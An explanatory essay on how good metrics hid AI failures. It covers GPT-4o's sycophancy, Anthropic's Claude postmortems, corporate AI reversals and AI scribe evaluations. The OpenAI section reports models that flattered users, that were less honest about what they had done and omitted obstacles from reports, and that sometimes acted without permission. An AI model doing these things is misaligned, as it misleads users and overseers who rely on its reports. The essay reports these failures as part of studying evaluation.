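OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", which is easy to say in hindsight. Testers may often dislike updates that turn out well, and a company that delays whenever somebody feels uneasy might never release anything.

Some illustrative numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault such as sycophancy, and that A/B tests give good results for 80% of the faulty updates and 80% of the sound ones. A good result then leaves the probability of a fault at 10%, because it is equally likely either way. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates but only 10% of sound ones, their unease raises the probability to 40%:

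(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If a delay would let the company find and fix the fault, it is worthwhile when a bad launch would cost more than 2.5 times as much as the delay. But if testers also feel uneasy about half of the updates that have no fault, their unease raises the probability of a fault to only 12%, and a bad launch would have to cost about 8.5 times as much as the delay to justify waiting.

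The value of the warning therefore depends on how often the testers raise false alarms, which OpenAI has not published. The good A/B result is evidence that users like the model, but it can't offset a warning about flattery if users also like flattery, as experiments suggest they do. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, even the 12% case might have justified waiting a week.

### What OpenAI did with its promise

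In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI soon began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so an improvement on a similar test was to be expected. Early A/B tests on live traffic are more convincing, with sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

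In October 2025, OpenAI released another update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. A company can pursue both safety and growth, but usage clearly remained a powerful metric at OpenAI.

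The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise came in September 2026, when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Both problems are matters of model behavior, which the old process did not formally treat as a reason to block a launch.

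But unlike in April 2025, OpenAI did not have to choose between good numbers and an expert's unease, because GPT-6.1 Astra had performed poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI also had unusual public reasons to be careful. The decision followed a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems, and Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

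A decline in honesty does not always block a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though the model was more prone to omit obstacles from its reports. Bad behavior can now stop a release at OpenAI, but there is no public case in which qualitative evidence alone did so while the metrics looked good.

### Faults that users found before the tests

At OpenAI, users' approval helped hide a fault before the launch. At Anthropic, users' complaints revealed faults that the company's own tests had missed, in 2025 and again in 2026.

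In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some responses worse. As Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains, one bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted how the model chose its next word. The first began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem much more common, and at its peak, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

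About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the episode, despite a fault rate of 0.8%. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault. In reality the rate varied, and a person whose message went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Still, a dashboard that counts requests can make a problem look much smaller than one that counts people.

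Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the three bugs produced contradictory complaints. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the change made that day. Anthropic fixed the routing bug on September 4, a month after it first appeared. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping to find the bugs.

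The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on its live systems. Seven months later, it published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to Claude Code and related products.

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 34 |
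| Clearing old reasoning when someone resumed an idle session | Faster, cheaper sessions | A bug cleared it repeatedly, so Claude forgot why it was doing things | 15 |
| Strict length limits on replies | Less text | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test | 4 |

All three changes were meant to save time or reduce the amount of text. Anthropic knew that the first traded some intelligence for speed, because its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users valued the lost intelligence more than the company had expected. The other two passed the company's checks. The length limits went through several weeks of testing, but the company found the 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of tests.

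Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. Its employees often used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce. By April 14, nine days before the postmortem, the complaints had become national business news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

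The 2025 promises mainly concerned the servers that run the models, whereas the 2026 faults came from the products built around the models, so the promises may still have achieved something. But improving the tests for one kind of fault had not given the company a reliable way to notice others.

User feedback misled OpenAI and helped Anthropic largely because the companies used it differently. OpenAI counted how many people in its A/B test liked the model, while Anthropic read specific reports, many from programmers who could run the code and see it fail. GPT-4o's users also gave useful reports after its launch, when they posted examples of its ridiculous praise. Many of them would probably have given one flattering answer a thumbs-up, but seeing many such answers together made the pattern obvious.

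Complaints are better evidence of a problem than of its cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in 2025 some Claude users suspected Anthropic of deliberately reducing quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and attributed the problems entirely to the bugs. Neither postmortem mentions a satisfaction score that looked good while Claude got worse, so these cases are evidence about the limits of internal tests rather than of surveys.

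### Calls that were supposed to disappear

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a union statement reported in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The employees whose jobs depended on that figure were the ones who noticed the problem. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts.

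News reports often combine the union's and the bank's accounts, but the accounts support different conclusions. The union's account comes from the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, and the bank's comes from a statement in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

| | Union's account | Bank's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | They were rising, and the bank offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones | No mention of call volumes |
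| The mistake | Managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase would continue for months | The assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" |
| The jobs | The bank would keep them but still pay affected staff who chose to leave | The roles were not redundant, and the bank apologized |

In its statement, the bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but not that the bot had failed or that the figure of 2,000 was false. The union had an interest in presenting the reversal as a defeat for management, and the bank in describing its mistake vaguely. Neither published the call records that would settle the matter.

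Both claims about calls could be true. Suppose customers made 5,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them. Staff would still have received 3,000 more calls a week, so the bank would have needed more people even though the bot was useful.

Even if calls fell by 2,000 a week, that would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each call avoided. If a typical call takes ten minutes of paid time, including breaks and waiting, 2,000 calls require about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, such as a wider reorganization. But anyone who saw the figure of 2,000 could have done this calculation before the bank announced the cuts, without knowing whether the bot gave good answers.

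### A good first month at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had better numbers than Commonwealth Bank. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents. Repeat inquiries, a rough indicator of whether problems were solved, had fallen by 25%. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profits by $40 million that year.

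In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organizing its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as proof that Klarna's AI assistant had failed and that its metrics had hidden the failure.

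No published data show which problems each metric missed. Klarna has not released later figures for satisfaction or repeat inquiries, so it is unclear whether either worsened. The assistant may have given worse answers than the early figures suggested, or it may have handled simple questions well while customers with difficult ones struggled to reach a capable person. Siemiatkowski's remark fits either explanation, but in the second case the fault would lie mainly with the cuts to human service.

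The first-month figures were also hard to interpret from the start. Klarna did not say whether the 25% drop in repeat inquiries was based on similar questions. If the assistant received the easy ones, repeat inquiries would probably fall even if it was no better than a person. A month is too short to see problems that surface later.

The speed figure doesn't measure how much work the assistant saved, either. At 160 hours each a month, 700 agents work about 6.7 million minutes, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. So the 11 minutes per conversation must have included waiting, or agents must have handled several chats at once. Customers could still have valued the shorter time, but the drop from 11 minutes to two doesn't mean the assistant was more than five times as efficient as a person.

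Klarna continued to rely on the assistant, and said in November 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. The company had partly reversed its policy on human service while expanding its use of AI, so the case is poor evidence that AI customer service doesn't work.

### Experienced engineers return at Ford

Ford's experience shows a similar problem outside customer service, though headlines have oversimplified it. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had brought in veteran engineers after relying too heavily on automated quality tools. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Many experienced technicians had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools.

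*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. They now run mandatory weekly design reviews, look for possible failures before a part reaches the factory, help train junior staff and reprogram AI tools. Ford told Motor1 that its total of more than 350 specialists includes internal promotions, so Ford did not rehire 350 people whom AI had replaced.

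Ford had good reason to worry about quality. By mid-2024, recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year, and in July 2025 it reached 90 recalls for the year, a record for any carmaker. But recalls often involve vehicles designed years earlier, so the total is weak evidence about the AI tools of 2025. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, called the costs a lagging metric and couldn't say when the number of recalls would start to fall.

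The main evidence of improvement is that Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study, a survey by the research firm JD Power (2026) that counts the problems buyers report in their first 90 days. It records buyers' experience rather than their satisfaction, but it cannot detect a part that will fail after five years.

The ranking also can't show how much the veterans contributed. Ford (2026) gives credit as well to a new organization that combined engineering and manufacturing, the replacement of about two-thirds of senior leaders in those areas, closer work with suppliers and more software testing. The company has also expanded its use of AI, with more than 1,000 cameras inspecting parts across 33 plants. Ford has not published what its automated quality systems reported before the veterans arrived, so there is no proof that good numbers outweighed warnings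 there. The case is better evidence that a company can lose the people who would have warned it.

### Why the warnings lost

Research on disasters helps explain how an organization can fail to act on a warning. The British sociologist Barry Turner examined 84 official reports on accidents and disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually had an "incubation period", during which events that conflicted with people's beliefs about danger accumulated without anyone understanding what they meant.

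One reason Turner gave for this is that organizations tend to dismiss complaints from outsiders, whom they assume to know less. In the Welsh village of Aberfan, a council engineer wrote in 1963 about the danger of coal waste piled above a school. In 1966 the waste slid down the hill and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Another reason is that a familiar danger, which Turner called a "decoy", can distract people from an unfamiliar one.

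OpenAI's case fits this description fairly well. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users. These dangers were real, but they also served as decoys. If the union's account is right, the Commonwealth Bank case fits Turner's work in another way, because the staff answering the phones knew that calls were rising, but it took a tribunal case to get the bank to heed them.

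In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how people came to accept warning signs as normal before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. They hadn't expected this damage from the design, but each time they analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly followed the rules and did not think they were gambling.

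Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can have the same effect. If five successive updates each made another 2% of replies flattering, each comparison would show a rise of 2 percentage points, but the total rise would be 10. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It has published no measurements that would show such a drift, but the March version it returned to, which it called balanced, was already too flattering.

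The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the engineers' own managers then withdrew it. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he couldn't quantify his concern but knew that the cold was "away from goodness". Vaughan argued that in NASA's culture, a judgment based on experience counted for little without numbers to support it. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when it would have been wiser to make the managers show that it was safe.

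OpenAI's testers similarly felt that the model was slightly off, but they had no sycophancy test to prove it and no authority to stop the launch. They did speak up, so this was not "organizational silence", a term the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken use for employees widely withholding concerns because they think speaking up is useless or dangerous. But if managers repeatedly overrule people who can't quantify their concerns, those people may eventually stop raising them, leaving the company with only the metrics.

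The comparison with a shuttle is imperfect because a company can restore an old model within about a day, whereas NASA could not call back a rocket. Software companies can therefore reasonably launch with less certainty, but they roll back only the faults they notice. OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within days because it was so extreme that people mocked it in public. A model that flattered users more subtly might have kept its good ratings for months.

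### What published cases leave out

These cases are a biased sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have millions of users, many of whom are programmers or write about technology, and Commonwealth Bank's employees had a union. A small insurer whose assistant gives wrong answers to elderly customers might never find out. Quiet failures are especially likely to be missing, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can write a postmortem about it.

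A company that reports many failures may be better at finding them. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. For the same reason, Anthropic's two detailed postmortems are not evidence that Claude is less reliable than products whose makers publish nothing.

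Published failures can also make good metrics look worse than they are. If 1,000 AI systems have good satisfaction and throughput figures, 900 of them might serve people well. Someone who reads only about ten of the 100 failures might conclude that good metrics are a bad sign, although 90% of the systems with good metrics succeed. But if those ten are the only failures made public, someone who counts only public failures will find ten out of 1,000 and put the failure rate at 1% instead of 10%.

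Most companies do not reverse their AI deployments, and even the companies in this section mostly corrected a particular decision and kept using AI. But this doesn't show how many deployments have succeeded. A company may keep a system because it works, because nobody has checked, or because it has already dismissed the people who used to do the work.

Before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers looked at the temperatures of past flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Anyone who studies only AI failures could make the same mistake. To learn when good metrics should worry a company, researchers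 would need records of the metrics and warnings from before many AI launches, including those that went well. No company has published such records for its AI systems.

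## Which outcome measures teams leave out

Companies rarely publish their dashboards, so it is hard to count which outcomes they leave off. It is easier to count what published evaluations include. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers on AI agents from January 2023 to April 2025.

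| Kind of measure | Share of papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | Task success, accuracy, speed |
| Safety and governance | 53% | Failure rates, compliance |
| Human-centered | 30% | Trust, usability, satisfaction |
| Economic | 30% | Cost savings, time savings |
| Any follow-up over time | 5% | Whether performance holds up |

The 5% is the most informative figure because a paper could include technical, human-centered and economic measures without recording any lasting outcome. Satisfaction scores count as human-centered, even when a language model produced them in place of a person, and time savings count as economic.

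The exact percentages are unreliable. The review reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers but 83% of the two groups combined, and a combined share should fall between the two. The human-centered figures have the same problem, at 34% and 57% separately and 30% combined. The review may have calculated these percentages from different sets of papers. It also warns that its sample may not reflect what companies do, since many keep their methods private.

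Education research has a similar gap. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. Many of the others were descriptive studies or reviews that never tried to establish cause. But of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomized trials or close substitutes, and only 32 of those met the standard. (A language model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed some.)

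Even the strong studies of AI in education rarely followed students for long. Some found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but none established whether AI produces long-term gains. Students often reported a better experience without learning more. Meta-analyses can't supply outcomes that nobody measured, and they can add errors. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

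### What studies of AI scribes measured

Hospitals keep detailed records and employ trained researchers, so they are probably better equipped than most organizations to measure their AI tools. One such tool, the AI scribe, listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and approves. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in everyday use. The table shows how many of the six assessed each subject.

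| Subject | With an established method | By informal impressions | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians' satisfaction | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| How faithfully notes tell the patient's story | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Effects on clinicians' reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Differences between groups of patients | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ekstrom chose the six examples for illustration, and no one else classified them. The hospitals may also have measured more than they published. But one deployment covered about 2.5 million visits, so a shortage of cases does not explain the missing outcome measures.

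Randomized trials have measured somewhat more. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial of two scribes with 238 doctors, partly funded by the University of California, Los Angeles. Its main outcome was time spent writing notes. One scribe cut that time by 9.5%, and the other did not change it significantly. The evidence on accuracy came from a survey in which doctors reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

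*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on a trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. Its main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfillment, and it also tracked patient follow-up within two weeks. Professional coders checked the diagnosis codes for 6,110 notes, and notes written with AI scored 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for those written without it. Researchers also interviewed 20 patients.

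Burnout is a sensible main outcome because hospitals often buy AI scribes to reduce it. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But patients also depend on accurate notes, and doctors who are less burned out can still sign inaccurate ones.

### Whether the answer was right and stayed right

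Checking answers against the facts reveals errors that users miss. Many teams skip this check because it requires an expert and a reliable source to compare the answer with. The University of California, Davis, found a fairly quick way to do it. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, not counting the time to read the note.

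The doctors found omissions in 18% of these drafts and made-up information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Among the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors left 14.9% unedited. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the medical record with a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower, because a doctor who notices a serious error will usually fix it. But a doctor can edit a note and still miss its worst error. The doctors were also rating notes on their own visits, and may have missed some mistakes both when they reviewed the notes and when they rated them.

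An AI scribe's error rate is easier to interpret beside a human one. HealthDay (2026) describes a test in which 30 people rated notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five standard cases. The AI notes scored lower, especially for thoroughness, organization and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the Wisconsin trial found no loss of note quality. A hospital therefore can't assume either result applies to its own scribe.

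A company can often check in its own records whether a problem stayed solved. Two weeks after a chat, the imaginary support desk could look up whether a refund was paid or a locked-out customer has logged in. These records usually belong to another department, and the weekly dashboard is finished before they are complete. Counting repeat contacts is easier, but it misses customers who gave up. The desk would learn more by counting problems instead of contacts, so that a customer who writes three times about one refund counts as one unsolved problem.

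### People who gave up and groups the average hides

A service's figures often leave out the people who abandon it. Suppose that 8,500 of the desk's 10,000 weekly contacts end with an answer, and 85% of those answers solve the problem. Of the 1,500 customers who leave before getting an answer, only 20% find a solution elsewhere. The desk reports a success rate of 85%, but the rate for everyone who asked for help is about 75%.

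*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of a hospital pilot, has a similar omission. It used system logs to show that a scribe saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day, but it analyzed only heavy users, who were 45 of the 79 participants. If the other 34 saved nothing, the average for everyone was less than eight minutes. The Wisconsin trial avoided this problem by analyzing clinicians in their assigned groups, however much they used the scribe.

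A support desk can start with everyone who opened a chat, check the accounts of those who left, and contact a random sample of them to ask what happened. Many won't reply, but even a few answers are better than assuming that people who said nothing were helped.

Averages can also hide a group that the system serves badly. If the assistant makes errors in 5% of English contacts and 30% of contacts in other languages, and a tenth of contacts are in other languages, the overall error rate is only 7.5%. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults but worse for children.

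Small groups produce few cases, and a company may not know its customers' language, age or disability. In the Wisconsin trial, 98.1% of visits were with patients who preferred English, so the trial could provide little evidence about patients who prefer another language. The usual remedy is to check a larger share of cases from small groups, then weight each group by its actual share of all cases when calculating the average. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for some groups. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of a public-service chatbot whose information is correct but in a format that some people with disabilities can't use.

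### Appeals, lost skills and rare harm

When an AI system helps decide insurance claims or benefits, appeals can reveal wrong decisions. Few teams see the results, because a different office hears the appeal months later. The share of appeals that succeed is also easy to misread. If a system rejects 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 win, then 80% of appeals succeed. But the share of all rejections that were wrong could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the 950 unappealed rejections were wrong. The organization can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of those 950 the way it reviews appeals.

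Testing users without the tool would show whether they are losing skills. The students in Turkey, for example, did worse on an exam after practicing with a chatbot. Managers may avoid such tests because they interrupt work and can feel threatening to employees. Sometimes existing records are enough. Walker and colleagues describe a study of an online math platform that compared text problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practicing the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests.

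The evidence on lost skills is mixed. In other studies in the review, American college students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. The effect may depend on whether students ask for explanations or finished work.

Rare severe harm is hard to measure because most studies are too small to include it. Doctors in the UCLA trial used the scribes in about 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. If a scribe caused a severe injury once in every 50,000 visits, a trial of that size would have a 74% chance of including none, but a deployment with 2.5 million visits would produce about 50 such injuries.

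A single hospital is unlikely to recognize the pattern, so vendors need to pool incident reports from all their customers. Teams can also record how much harm each error could have done, as the doctors at Davis did, rather than wait for an injury.

Combining such results into one score is risky. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a weighted average of technical, human-centered, temporal and contextual scores. With their example weights, a system that scored zero on the human-centered part and perfectly on the rest would still get 0.75 out of 1. A separate limit on severe harm would prevent good results elsewhere from offsetting that harm.

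### People who never use the system

Many AI systems also affect people who have no contact with the AI or the person operating it, and who may not know the system exists. These people can't leave a rating or abandon a chat, and because they aren't users, even a complete record of users' outcomes would omit them.

Holmes and colleagues give the example of a railway that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. The recruiters who use the tool might like it because it shortens their lists. The applicants bear much of the risk, and so do passengers, because the job is a safety-critical post controlling trains. The railway will learn how well its new employees perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. It could find out more by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants, without telling the interviewers about the ranking.

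Two older cases show how much harm can go unmeasured when an organization looks only at the results it wants for itself.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care they needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores were high enough for automatic selection. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

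The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a team that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem by comparing the scores with the same patients' diagnoses and test results, which the hospital already had. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

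Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system searched claims for discrepancies and accused many claimants of fraud without human review. The penalties could be four times the benefits in question, and the state collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong.

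A dashboard that counted fraud findings and money recovered would have made MiDAS look like a success. A low number of appeals would not have shown that the findings were right, because the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer checked. Reviewing a random sample of findings in the first month would probably have revealed the problem, since almost any sample would have been mostly mistakes.

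Researchers also tend to measure the system more than its effects on people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only 25% assessed how people interact with the output. Many of the measures had little connection to where people experience harm. Most of these papers date from 2023 or earlier, so newer research may have a different balance.

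### Which reasons for not measuring are sound

Teams have understandable reasons for leaving these outcomes out. Most often, the results take too long to appear, checking them costs too much, privacy rules forbid checking, nobody could tell what caused them, or someone else has the data.

Teams can't always wait for an outcome before making a decision. A school can't postpone buying software for three years to see what students remember, but it can still test the students in three years and use the results for its next purchase. Many outcomes arrive much sooner than teams suggest. A refund, for example, takes days or weeks.

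Cost is a sound objection to checking everything, but a weak one to checking a sample. The imaginary desk pays about $8,000 a week in software fees. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, 20 hours of checking costs $800 a week, or a tenth of that. The objection is stronger when only a doctor or lawyer can judge the answer, though the potential harm is usually greater in those cases too. (How many cases a team should check depends on how rare the failures are.)

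Privacy can be a real obstacle to measuring outcomes, especially when a team needs to know people's ethnicity or read their medical conversations. It is a less convincing reason not to measure when the team only needs to know whether the company paid a refund. People may also agree if asked. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% of patients consented to the scribe, but their own clinician asked them, so that rate may not apply to a later survey.

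If more customers leave and the cause is unclear, a company has good reason not to blame the AI. But it doesn't need a control group to establish that a particular answer was wrong. Where the cause matters, the company can introduce the system to randomly chosen customers first, as T-Tech did, and compare them with the rest. This is much easier before a full launch, because afterward every customer has the system.

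The division of data between the vendor and its client is often the hardest problem to solve.

| Information | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, model versions, how much users edited drafts | The vendor, and sometimes the client |
| Refunds, medical records, appeals | The client |
| What happened after someone went elsewhere | That person, or another organization |

The vendor can see that a conversation ended but not whether the refund arrived. The client can check that, but may not know which version of the model gave the answer. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can change its AI scribe without notice, so the tool may not work the same way in week 15 as it did in week 2. The Wisconsin team therefore monitored rolling two-week periods for sudden changes in how clinicians documented their visits.

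At Davis, technical problems limited the vendor's editing data to 960 of the 7,545 individual notes, with none from dermatology, obstetrics and gynecology, or endocrinology. But matching records was practical where both sides had them. The hospital linked all but nine of its 356 rated notes to the vendor's data.

A team whose AI system already runs under an old contract may have a sound excuse for leaving out an outcome measure if the necessary record is missing. That excuse is poor for a new purchase, because the buyer can require a shared case number, access to the logs and notice of model changes. Small clients may lack the bargaining power to get these terms and would have to rely on larger clients or regulators to demand them.

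### Why more data may not answer the question

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring often can't support a comparison, even when every entry is accurate. A company with millions of logged conversations may therefore wrongly think it has enough evidence.

The main example is self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California had to report disengagements, which are usually cases where the human driver took over. A company that tests on quiet roads will probably report fewer than one that tests in a busy city, even if its cars are no safer. Federal crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to have more crashes.

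The same mistakes are possible at a support desk. Suppose a manager compares complaints about the assistant with complaints about human staff.

| | Human staff | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints | 50 (1.0%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Errors that lead to a complaint | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| Actual errors | 150 (3%) | 400 (4%) |

The assistant has a 60% lower complaint rate than the other service but a higher error rate. Customers might complain less because the assistant's wrong answers are more convincing, or because they can't find the complaint form. Data from ten times as many contacts would make both complaint rates more precise, but a manager who relied on them would still be wrong about which service makes fewer errors.

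Even the actual error rates might not be a fair comparison, because the staff may receive harder questions than the AI. The manager would have to compare similar questions, or assign questions at random, and check the AI's and the staff's answers the same way.

Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify five things before looking at the data: the question, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for that outcome to occur, the setting, and the comparison. They argue for this approach but do not test whether it improves decisions. Operational data can support a comparison when evaluators specify all five. An early analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars compared their crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers, a comparison that public crash reports alone could not support.

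That analysis depended on mileage records from Waymo, which had a stake in the result. AI vendors often have the same conflict of interest, but excluding their data would usually make the evaluation worse. Clients can instead ask a vendor to publish its definitions and methods and to let someone independent repeat the analysis.

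## When an early measure predicts a later outcome

A team that plans to measure the right outcome often has to act before that outcome is known. A support desk can't wait a year to learn whether a new assistant drives customers away, so it needs a leading indicator, a measure that changes early and predicts the later outcome. It's easy to see whether a measure changes early, but many measures are called leading indicators without evidence that they are reliable enough to act on.

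### Injury rates at a refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Judged by its injury rate, the refinery had looked unusually safe. As Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, recounts, the rate was one third of the industry average. In 2004 it had improved so much that BP made an additional payment to the whole workforce. (Three people died there that year, but the rate excluded deaths.)

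Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and other everyday hazards. Explosions come from escaping flammable material, and they are so rare that they hardly affect the injury rate. Engineers call the prevention of such accidents "process safety". Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often staff get hurt at work.

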